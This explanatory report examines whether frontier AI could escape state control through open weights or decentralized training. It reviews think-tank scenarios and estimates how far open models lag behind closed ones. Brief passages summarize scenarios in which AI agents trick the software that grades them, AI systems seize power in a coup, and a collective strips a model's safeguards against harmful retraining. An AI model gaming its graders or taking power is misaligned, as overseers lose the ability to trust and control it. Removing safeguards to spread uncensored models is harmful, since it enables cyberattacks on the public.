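# Decentralized and open-source frontier AI: could the most capable systems come from outside any state's control?

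## What would a stateless AI future be?

The most capable AI systems come from a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, and a government can give each of those companies orders. In a stateless AI future, no government, alone or with a few others, could decide who gets frontier-level AI or halt its development. The frontier means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given date, so the standard rises as systems improve.

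A stateless AI future would lack the kind of control that the US government exercised in June 2026. The Trump administration ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to block non-Americans from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening users was so complicated that Anthropic took both offline for everybody. OpenAI soon accepted a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6, then its latest model, under which the government had to approve every new customer. The newspaper Dawn reported that these moves drew businesses towards downloadable models, many of them Chinese, which neither their makers nor a government can take back.

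In a stateless AI future, states would still tax AI companies, prosecute people who misuse models and buy AI for their own armies. But they would lack some or all of the power to control the most capable AI systems.

### How a frontier model is made and used

A large language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that developers set by training. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model without asking the people who trained it.

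Training starts with pre-training. The developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text in batches. The model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. Thousands of chips do this at once on different batches, and they must keep sharing their changes so that they all work on the same model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips that update one another several times a second, over billions of updates. Developers like to put their chips in one building because of this traffic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey that a group of governments initiated, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from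 scratch.

Compute is the field's word for the computing power that goes into training or running a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. A common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model with 72 billion weights that learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second at its theoretical peak. A single H100 would therefore need fifteen years for the job, at a speed that no chip sustains in practice. To compare mixed collections of hardware, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents,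 the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

Pre-training produces a model that continues text. Developers then refine it, increasingly with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rewards the good attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because software can check the answers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that the machines generating the attempts need to exchange far less data than machines doing pre-training, so this stage is easier to spread over distant sites.

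Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. It also takes compute, and more than it did a few years ago, because recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A group can therefore have the weights and still lack the machines to use them at scale.

Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Because distillation requires an existing model to learn from, it mostly spreads capability that someone else has already paid to develop.

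### Three routes

Governments could lose control of frontier AI in three ways. A company may train a model in the usual way and then publish the weights. Many independent owners may pool their machines to train a model that none of them could train alone. Or a loose research collective, a group of people with no common employer who share code, data and results, may do the scientific and engineering work that laboratories now do in private. AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public* describes a similar current project, which aims to assemble an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components.

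Decentralized training and open release can be combined. Covenant-72B was trained over the internet on machines belonging to many participants, and its weights were then published. But a model trained this way need not be open. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes pooled training in which no participant can ever extract the whole model. Long, who works at the start-up Pluralis Research, argues that contributors will supply serious computing power only if they own a share of something outsiders cannot copy. Such a model would have neither a single owner nor public weights. Long calls the obvious worry about it the "No-Off Problem", meaning that no one party could halt a model that a whole network had trained and was running.

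An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its maker publishes the data and training code. An open-source model comes with its weights, its training code and enough information about its data to rebuild it. This is close to the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Journalists and politicians often confuse the two terms. Xinhua's *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model* (2026), for example, is about Kimi K3, an open-weight model. OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* treats openness as a spectrum instead. The distinction matters for state control because people who have only a model's weights can run and modify it, but if its maker stops publishing, they have no recipe for the next one.

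The other pair is distributed and decentralized training, and here Kryś and colleagues did the useful work of pulling the two apart. Distributed training means training one model across several distant sites under one coordinating owner. Large companies do it because a single site cannot always get enough electricity. Decentralized training uses machines that many independent parties contribute, usually over the ordinary internet. Kryś and colleagues sort examples by the number of parties and the number of places:

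| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Grok 3 (xAI) | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI): distributed |
| Many parties | no known example | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect): decentralized |

Their definition of decentralized training is stricter, since it also rules out any central coordinating entity. They concede that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralized in 2025, so the definition, taken literally, covered none of them. INTELLECT-1 admitted only approved participants, according to Lidin and colleagues. It makes more sense to define decentralized training by who owns the machines, and to ask separately who is in charge.

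The distinction matters because policy writers often confuse the two. The article in Transformer has "decentralized" in its headline but is mostly about companies linking their own data centers. It concludes that governments can still keep track of who trains frontier models because only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train them. That is a good argument about distributed training, but it does not apply to a large group of small owners, for whom the question is whether they could ever gather enough compute.

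### Four questions to ask of any route

"Open" and "decentralized" are labels that developers choose for themselves, and they say little about who is in control. Four plainer questions do better:

1. Who pays for the model and trains it?
2. Who holds the weights?
3. Who has the machines to run it?
4. Who could stop it?

Each of the first three concerns something a government might gain control of: a budget, a file, a building full of chips. The fourth must be asked separately about training, publication and use, because the answers can differ greatly, as two models from July 2026 show.

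Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced **Kimi K3** in the middle of the month. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and scored close to the best American systems on popular benchmarks, though The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes that it was well behind them in mathematics and cyber capabilities. One company paid for and trained it, but states influenced its development from the start. American export controls limit the chips Chinese developers can buy, while the Chinese leadership has publicly embraced open releases. Anthropic and American officials also accuse Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. If they are right, part of K3's ability came from a closed American model.

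In its first days, K3 was as easy to control as any closed model. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot held the only copy, sold access to it, and had to stop taking new subscribers within three days because it had run out of computing capacity. An order from Beijing at that point could have kept the weights private for good.

Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, so anyone could now hold a copy. Far fewer people could run the model, because even at four bits per weight the file fills 1.4 terabytes, nearly three times the memory of the biggest Apple desktop that Kryś and colleagues mention. Most users will therefore reach K3 through hosting companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Krywko interviewed, sees this as the commercial point of the release, since other firms now supply the computing power that Moonshot could not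 afford. But a government can order hosting companies on its territory to drop a model, and Moonshot also keeps some control over these companies. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, a hosting business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it may use K3 commercially.

Nobody can recall the file once it is released. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that copies are hard to trace once versions of a model have spread. K3 is therefore stateless only from the day of its release, and only as that fixed model. Its successor will start out on Moonshot's machines, under Chinese law.

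**Pluralis-8B** comes much closer to the popular picture of AI without an owner. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers, joining and leaving as they pleased, trained it over 40 days on 330 machines, mostly consumer graphics cards on home or office connections. It has 8.6 billion weights, about one three-hundredth as many as K3. The paper's figures for speed and efficiency imply that the pool had roughly the computing power of 40 H100s.

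The volunteers gave their hardware and electricity, while Pluralis Research, a venture-backed company, designed the system and ran the services around it. The software cut the model into seven consecutive stages and gave each machine only one, so that, according to the paper, no single party ever possesses all the weights. That is true of the volunteers but harder to believe of the company, whose own machines averaged the weights within each stage and regularly saved checkpoints to cloud storage. Running the model is easy by comparison, since at two bytes per weight it takes up about 17 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

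Pluralis could have stopped the training run. Every machine had to apply to a central service, the Authorizer, which checked its hardware and software, assigned it a stage and issued a credential that soon expired. To expel a participant, the company only had to decline to renew the credential. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", and they hope to build a protocol with no central orchestration later. A court order against Pluralis would have ended the training, regardless of who owned the graphics cards.

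Covenant-72B, the larger run from March 2026, had a different weak point. It rewarded contributors through a blockchain and let them join without approval, but it expected each to supply at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips. People who own such machines are much easier to find than people with gaming computers.

### A matter of degree

The strong model came from a company within its government's reach, and the model that volunteers trained was small and could be shut down. The interesting cases are futures that are stateless in some respects but not in others.

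One measure of how far AI has moved beyond state control is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag is a few months, a government that restricts access to the newest closed model delays the spread of its capabilities by only that long. If the lag is several years, the government still decides who can use the most capable systems. A stateless future also requires a continuing supply of new open-weight models, because a released model stays available forever but does not stay at the frontier. A government that cannot recall old weights may still regain control by preventing new releases.

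Another measure is how many governments would have to cooperate to stop development. If the United States and China could stop it together, AI would not be stateless in the sense used here, even if neither could stop it alone. If it would take fifty governments, AI would be stateless for most practical purposes.

Much of the existing thinking about AI governance assumes a small number of actors. Race-based plans are governance proposals in which a few competing states must win, deter one another or agree. All three versions require each state to be able to direct the developers on its own territory and find out roughly what its rivals' developers are doing. For that, the plans often rely on compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips and data centers it needs. A treaty between two governments is worth little if a third party that neither controls can build what they have agreed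 not to build. The opinion piece *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) argues that the usual picture of a contest between the United States and China already overlooks such a party, decentralized AI. Pluralis-8B appeared the same month, and its 40 H100-equivalents suggest that this third competitor is still far behind. Open weights are the more immediate difficulty for these plans, because the competitor is then a company from one of the two states, giving its work away.

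## Which published scenarios describe one, and why are there so few?

Think tanks write scenarios, which are short accounts of imagined futures, so that officials can test their plans against them. Several have recently written scenarios about very advanced AI, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Five of these projects describe 27 futures in total, and the clearest description of one in which the most capable AI is outside any state's control takes up less than two pages.

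### Cheap AGI

Those two pages come from *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report by RAND, an American research organization that works on security policy. Pavel and colleagues sorted possible futures by whether a single actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely, and by whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. This gave them eight scenarios, which they revised after interviewing 26 AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers. In "The Wild Frontier", several actors race and both the United States and its adversaries lose power.

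The scenario begins when export controls fail, new producers catch up, and advanced AI chips become easy to get. Models spread too, because developers publish powerful ones, thieves steal the weights, or AGI turns out to be cheaper and easier to build than expected. Many governments, companies and private groups then run AGI for their own purposes. The leading developers try to keep control of superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans in every field, but less cautious developers build it too. People give AGI systems tasks too complicated for anyone to check, and some systems malfunction and damage infrastructure. Governments run short of resources as they deal with criminals, political radicals, hostile states and sudden automation all at once.

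Pavel and colleagues say the key assumption is that AGI is cheap and easy to develop and deploy, but their scenario does not always require this. A company could spend billions on an AGI and then publish the weights, though AGI would then stay outside state control only as long as somebody kept publishing. If AGI were cheap to build, governments would have no supplier to pressure, and the lack of state control could last.

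RAND calls races between several actors "decentralized", which can mislead because the term also covers scenarios in which governments stay firmly in charge. Two examples are a coalition of democracies that leads the world in AGI and a new cold war between the United States and China. In another RAND scenario, "The AGI Coup", every government loses control because AGI systems built by a few companies seize power, which has little to do with wide access to the technology.

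### Slow progress

*The future of AI* (Centre for Future Generations, 2025), published by a European think tank in July 2025, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. In "Plateau", progress is slow and development is spread out. Companies run out of good text on the internet, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks, and investors lose patience. Meanwhile, developers get better at compressing strong models until they run on phones and laptops, and community groups adapt them to local languages and needs. In 2027 FrontierAI, a fictional market leader, makes a last bet on a training run five times larger than any before it.

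In the ending called "A Bright Winter", the bet fails. AI shares collapse and many start-ups close, but the largest companies survive. Existing open models keep prices low, and people have time to get used to the technology. Cybercrime rises, though large organizations defend themselves well enough. By 2029 AI is an ordinary tool that nearly everyone can use. Of the decentralized futures the think tanks describe in detail, this is the most peaceful, partly because the models have stopped getting more dangerous.

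In "Decentralised Mayhem" the bet pays off. The steps are more specific than anything in RAND's version:

1. Rivals hire FrontierAI's researchers and learn how the new system works.
2. Four months later OmniAI, an American open-weight company, has a model that is about as good. It publishes the weights but keeps back the software that turns the model into a reliable agent. It also designs the weights to resist retraining for harmful purposes.
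3. Volunteers quickly write their own agent software.
4. In December 2027 a research collective defeats the protection without making the model any worse, and uncensored copies spread online.
5. Hackers automate their work. Ransomware hits shops, logistics networks and local governments, and the American authorities cause billions in damage when they shut down infected servers.
6. The United States, the EU and China pass matching laws against publishing any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP.

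The chaos lasts for months, until three authorities jointly stop the supply of new open models, so that world was never fully stateless by the definition used here.

A Canadian project reached a similar arrangement by a different method. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026) report on a workshop that their think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), held with Canada's Privy Council Office in March 2025. They combined five speeds of progress, two levels of human control over AI and three numbers of leading developers into 30 possible futures, then picked five. Of those five, only the two in which AI has not reached AGI by 2030 have many developers at the frontier.

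In one of these, "AI Stall", AI hardly improves after 2026, companies in most countries catch up, and open models help make AI affordable for anyone with a phone. In the other, "Precarious Precipice", AI keeps improving quickly and training becomes cheaper, until most states and even large companies have advanced models of their own. Criminals and hostile states have them too, and the world is one breakthrough away from AGI. In CIGI's scenarios with superintelligence that humans can control, power belongs either to a single actor or to a few rivals, such as one in the United States and one in China.

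Even CIGI's "multiple actors" category is narrow. Its example is ten or more companies with similar capabilities in the United States, China and elsewhere. A network of volunteers who train a model together does not clearly fit anywhere in the grid.

### Hopeful versions

People who want AI to be decentralized describe it more optimistically. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, has published two possible paths for AI up to 2035, one of them called d/acc, for decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration. In it, many groups develop technology from the bottom up and prioritize what helps societies protect themselves, while new coordination tools speed up science and government. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, was one of the advisers. The announcement, *Two new AI futures mapped out*, presents the paths as starting points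 for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements", and ties some of their milestones to public forecasting questions. The Future of Life Institute's podcast introduced them as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI".

A d/acc world would spread technology widely, but that would not by itself put the technology outside any state's control. Democratic governments could fund much of it and might still be able to stop a frontier training run.

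Brukhman went further in July 2026, arguing that something other than a country could win the AI race. He is the founder and chief executive of CoinFund, which holds investments in decentralized AI infrastructure companies, so he stands to gain if people believe him.

Brukhman's argument is mostly about money. Open models are expensive to build but cost almost nothing to copy, so the companies that publish them are subsidizing everyone else. He expects that to push AI back towards a few rich companies unless somebody finds another way to pay for open models. A network could do this by giving a financial return to people who contribute computing power or help refine a model, using cryptocurrency technology for the payments. The network would become more powerful as more people joined. Brukhman also sees an advantage in running it on millions of privately owned machines around the world, which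 nobody could sanction or seize.

The economic part of this is worth taking seriously, because nobody has shown that companies will give away expensive models indefinitely. Other parts are weaker. Brukhman writes that Pluralis-8B trained on thousands of graphics processors, but its developers report 330 machines in their own paper. He says open communities can win with specialized models for fields such as biology and mathematics, which he says do not need a frontier laboratory's resources. Those models could be very useful without advancing the frontier. He also gives no date, so it would be hard to show that he was wrong.

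| Scenario | Speed of progress | Source of capability | Who gains power | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wild Frontier | Fast, as far as superintelligence | Cheap AGI, available chips, published or stolen models | Companies, criminals and other private groups | Disorder that governments struggle to contain |
| A Bright Winter | Stalls by 2027 | Existing open models and smaller, cheaper ones | Ordinary users, alongside the largest companies | AI becomes an everyday tool |
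| Decentralised Mayhem | One late jump, then slower | Published weights from one company | Hackers, then governments and closed companies | A ban on large open releases |
| AI Stall | Almost none after 2026 | Many companies that catch up | Quick adopters and wealthy militaries | Economic growth with more misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Fast, but short of AGI | Cheaper training, open and closed models | Quick adopters | Unresolved, with AGI one breakthrough away |
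| The d/acc pathway | Fastest for defensive technology | Bottom-up projects and coordination tools | Many communities and institutions | A more resilient society by 2035 |
| Brukhman's forecast | Rapid growth in pooled training | Privately owned machines whose owners earn a return | The network's contributors | A network wins the race |

### Does decentralized have to mean slow or chaotic?

In the think tanks' scenarios, decentralized AI usually comes with slow progress, disorder, or both. The two hopeful scenarios at the bottom of the table come from an investor and an institute exploring alternatives to the race. This pattern is important if it reflects something real about the technology, but it could also come from how the think tanks chose their scenarios.

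There is a decent argument for linking decentralization with slow progress. Cass-Beggs and da Mota point out that the first developer to automate AI research, if it also has a lot of compute, might make decades of progress in a few months, too fast for anyone else to keep up. If the leader stalls, others have time to catch up.

But this works only if the leader keeps its discoveries to itself. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also list several things that would help the others, including open publication, stolen weights and distillation, and they do not estimate whether these would outweigh the leader's advantages. Their report gives five considerations for choosing its scenarios, but none explains why it should exclude a world with many developers once AI reaches AGI.

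The Centre for Future Generations revised the ending of its fastest scenario, "Takeoff", after two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, released competitive open-weight models. In the new ending, developers are spread more widely around the world. Fast and decentralized progress therefore does appear in the literature, but only as a late addition. The Centre made the change in its final review rounds, too late for structured feedback from its outside experts.

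Pavel and colleagues give more explicit reasoning for the link with disorder. They argue that when many groups can build AGI, some will skip safety work and gain a competitive advantage by doing so, and governments will face several kinds of attack at once. They compare the situation with cyberattacks and with the fear in the 1960s that many more countries would soon have nuclear weapons. The nuclear comparison is an odd choice, since only nine countries have such weapons today.

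A bigger problem is that the ending of "The Wild Frontier" depends heavily on an assumption about whether defense keeps pace with attack, which the number of developers alone doesn't determine. In RAND's own scenario about a coalition of democracies, several countries also develop AGI, but defensive uses keep pace with offensive ones and wide deployment helps society protect itself. If the same were true in "The Wild Frontier", it would end much less badly.

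RAND had also tied nonstate control to disorder before the interviews started. Its interviewers described a handful of possible futures to each expert, and only one had nonstate actors in control. That future was called "Anarchy", was listed under "Governance Loses", and included weakened states, fragmented societies and pervasive threats. The experts could suggest other futures, but the interviewers didn't offer them an orderly version of nonstate control.

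The Centre for Future Generations says it left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. Its researchers began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can automate AI research and whether anyone has published a model trained with more than $10^{27}$ FLOP. These questions have $2^9 = 512$ possible sets of answers, and the researchers discarded sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. If misuse is treated as one of the nine questions, leaving out this combination removes 128 sets, a quarter of the total.

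The argument linking decentralization to slow progress is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The link with disorder is partly argued and partly built into the method. Neither link justifies treating an orderly, fast-moving and decentralized future as impossible. Whether decentralization would lead to disorder depends heavily on how well defenses work.

### What has happened since

Of these scenarios, "Plateau" has matched events least well. It predicted that AI agents would still lose track during long tasks in 2026. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers its current tests unreliable beyond that length.

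In "Plateau", investment also dries up, but Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to spend 77 percent more than the year before. Talk of an AI arms race also largely fades in the scenario by the end of 2026, which does not fit well with the American order to Anthropic in June.

Progress could still slow later, but "A Bright Winter" now needs a different starting point. So does "AI Stall", which Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves call "highly unrealistic given recent trends". This leaves a gap in the literature, because these were the calmest decentralized futures that the think tanks had worked out in detail, and both assumed AI would not improve much.

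"The Wild Frontier" has held up better, but only partly. Companies publish powerful models, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, but training a leading system from scratch still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so RAND's key assumption has not come true. The present looks more like part of another of the Centre's scenarios, "Big AI", in which investors persuade OmniAI to keep its best models closed and publish only older or smaller ones. Brukhman notes that Alibaba has released three closed models in a row and that Meta is moving towards a mix of open and closed releases.

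### Why so few?

Relying on AI experts does not explain much of the shortage of such scenarios. In RAND's report, Pavel and colleagues fairly warn that they interviewed mainly AI experts, so their scenarios may give too much weight to technical matters and repeat the experts' blind spots. But people who think mainly about technology ought to notice if training becomes cheaper. Many of the interviewees did bring up decentralization, and it worried them. They said that a world with few AGI systems might be easier to govern and that a world with many would put AGI in untrustworthy hands.

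A more serious problem is that the projects share many of the same people. The experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations included Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote the CIGI report, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed forecast of how AGI might arrive. They also included Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for his support. The Centre sensibly excluded people with direct ties to industry, to keep commercial interests from influencing the work, but this also excluded anyone who builds open models or runs decentralized training for a living. None of the affiliations on its list belongs to such a project. The five sets of scenarios are therefore not independent. No study has measured how much this affected their content, so the effect can only be inferred.

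Decentralized scenarios may also be rare because a story is easier to write with a few characters. *AI 2027* aimed to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", which meant following one future out of many. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and it offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. A crowd of thousands lacks the leader, budget and launch date that a company can have, and its decisions are hard to put on a timeline. Even "Decentralised Mayhem" is mostly about FrontierAI and OmniAI, and the unnamed collective that sets off the disaster appears in only one step. This explanation, too, is an untested inference from how the stories read.

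The intended readers matter more, and the evidence for their influence is better. According to *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND's AGI initiative exists to answer the question of how the US government should respond. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House asked experts for papers on the dynamics of the AGI race, so Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) assumed a race from the start. CIGI looked for scenarios that would raise new issues for national security policy. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 72 percent of respondents placed misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to the United States. Readers like these want to know what could go wrong and what their government could do about it. They would have nothing to prevent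 in a stateless future that goes well, and little they could do about one that goes badly. For the sake of policy relevance, the Centre left out powerful open models without large-scale misuse, and no other project says outright that usefulness to policymakers shaped its list.

*How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a RAND newsletter about the report, shows the same tendency. It names three of the eight scenarios but not "The Wild Frontier", though one newsletter is weak evidence.

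Finally, scenario writers may believe that compute requirements rule out such a future. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Big AI" scenario, the cost of training shuts newcomers out of the frontier, and in RAND's cold-war scenario it leaves the United States and China ahead of everyone else. They may well be right, but a scenario was not supposed to need a high probability to be included. Pavel and colleagues chose theirs for their impact rather than their likelihood, and they quote the economist Thomas Schelling on "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". CIGI gave a full scenario to a stall that its own writers considered highly unrealistic. A world of fast progress and many independent developers could have been given a full scenario too, even by people who doubted that it would happen.

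## How close do open-weight models come to the frontier, and what keeps them there?

For most of 2026, the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on who measured the gap and how. The gap used to be wider. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis that uses the WeirdML benchmark, Meta's open Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the first really capable open one, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later.

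### Measuring the lag

Open-weight models lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each day studied, it takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. An earlier Epoch study found an average lag of three months.

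The size of the lag depends on what counts as "clearly better". Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch resamples its data many times and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples, a threshold that favors open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from the previous August (150) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). But its error range of 148 to 159 also includes the score of GPT-5.4, from March 2026. If Epoch instead requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grows from four months to six.

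The six-month figure fits the rest of Epoch's data better. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lag of four months should correspond to a gap of

$$14 \times \frac{4}{12} \approx 4.7 \text{ points}$$

Epoch observed an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to gain that much.

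A lag of a few months is a bigger difference in ability than it sounds when measured by the length of task a model can complete. If that length doubles every four months, an open model that lags by $L$ months can handle tasks only $2^{-L/4}$ times as long as the best closed model can. That is half as long for a four-month lag and a quarter as long for an eight-month lag.

The lag also changes from day to day. It is smallest when a new open model comes out and then grows until the next one. If the best open model is four months behind at release and nobody publishes a better one for six months, the lag will reach ten months before it falls again, and will average seven. Some estimates look only at release day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite score, and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai,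 matched what GPT-5.4 had achieved 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, compared with GLM-5.2's 51.

### Why the estimates disagree

In spring 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The model's developer had reported results about as good as those of closed models released two months earlier.

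CAISI's method comes from school testing, where examiners need to compare students and exam questions on one scale. It gives each model $i$ a capability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI then finds the values that best fit the results, with equal weight for cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times better.

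The difference between two months and eight came from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The gap was about as wide on a private set of abstract puzzles, where V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

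CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern. Z.ai placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 80 for Claude Mythos Preview. Overall, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The report's three mathematics contests did little to distinguish the models, because every model scored about 95 percent or more on all of them.

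Developers can raise a model's score on public benchmarks faster than its general ability by training on similar problems, or by trying many versions of the model and keeping the one that scores highest. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and estimated that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Less formally, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and so not a neutral source, writes in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong while lacking some of the ability to generalize that closed models have.

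Private tests can also be biased. Testers who run an open model through an outside hosting company may get a degraded version, which makes the gap look larger than it is. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro itself and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own GPQA result. All these comparisons leave out unreleased closed models, so the real frontier may be further ahead.

Financial analysts sometimes use a simpler measure, the gap in benchmark scores. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an October finding by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese model trailed its American rivals by 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The finding came from one benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. A two-point difference between high scores is weak evidence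 of how many months separate the models.

For state control, cyber capabilities may be the most important to measure, since they caused much of the alarm about Mythos. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

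UK AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. It also warns that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April's large jump with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the result could not show whether open models would soon make the same jump. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from October, that the best open model, by then GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

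| Source | Date | Open models tested | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best available each day | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| DeepSeek's own results | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 2 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 |
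| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Six months is a reasonable single estimate of the lag in 2026. It is harder to say whether the lag is growing, because the cyber figures fell and then perhaps rose again, and Epoch's two general figures cover very different lengths of time. By late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best open model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. That gap is twice June's, but Artificial Analysis changed its methodology in between, so the two are not strictly comparable.

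### The leading open models

The open model with 47 points was Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3. Like K3, it has about 2.8 trillion weights, but as a mixture-of-experts model it uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports Moonshot's own results, including a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The gap is much wider on the Artificial Analysis index, which is a reason to be careful with that comparison.

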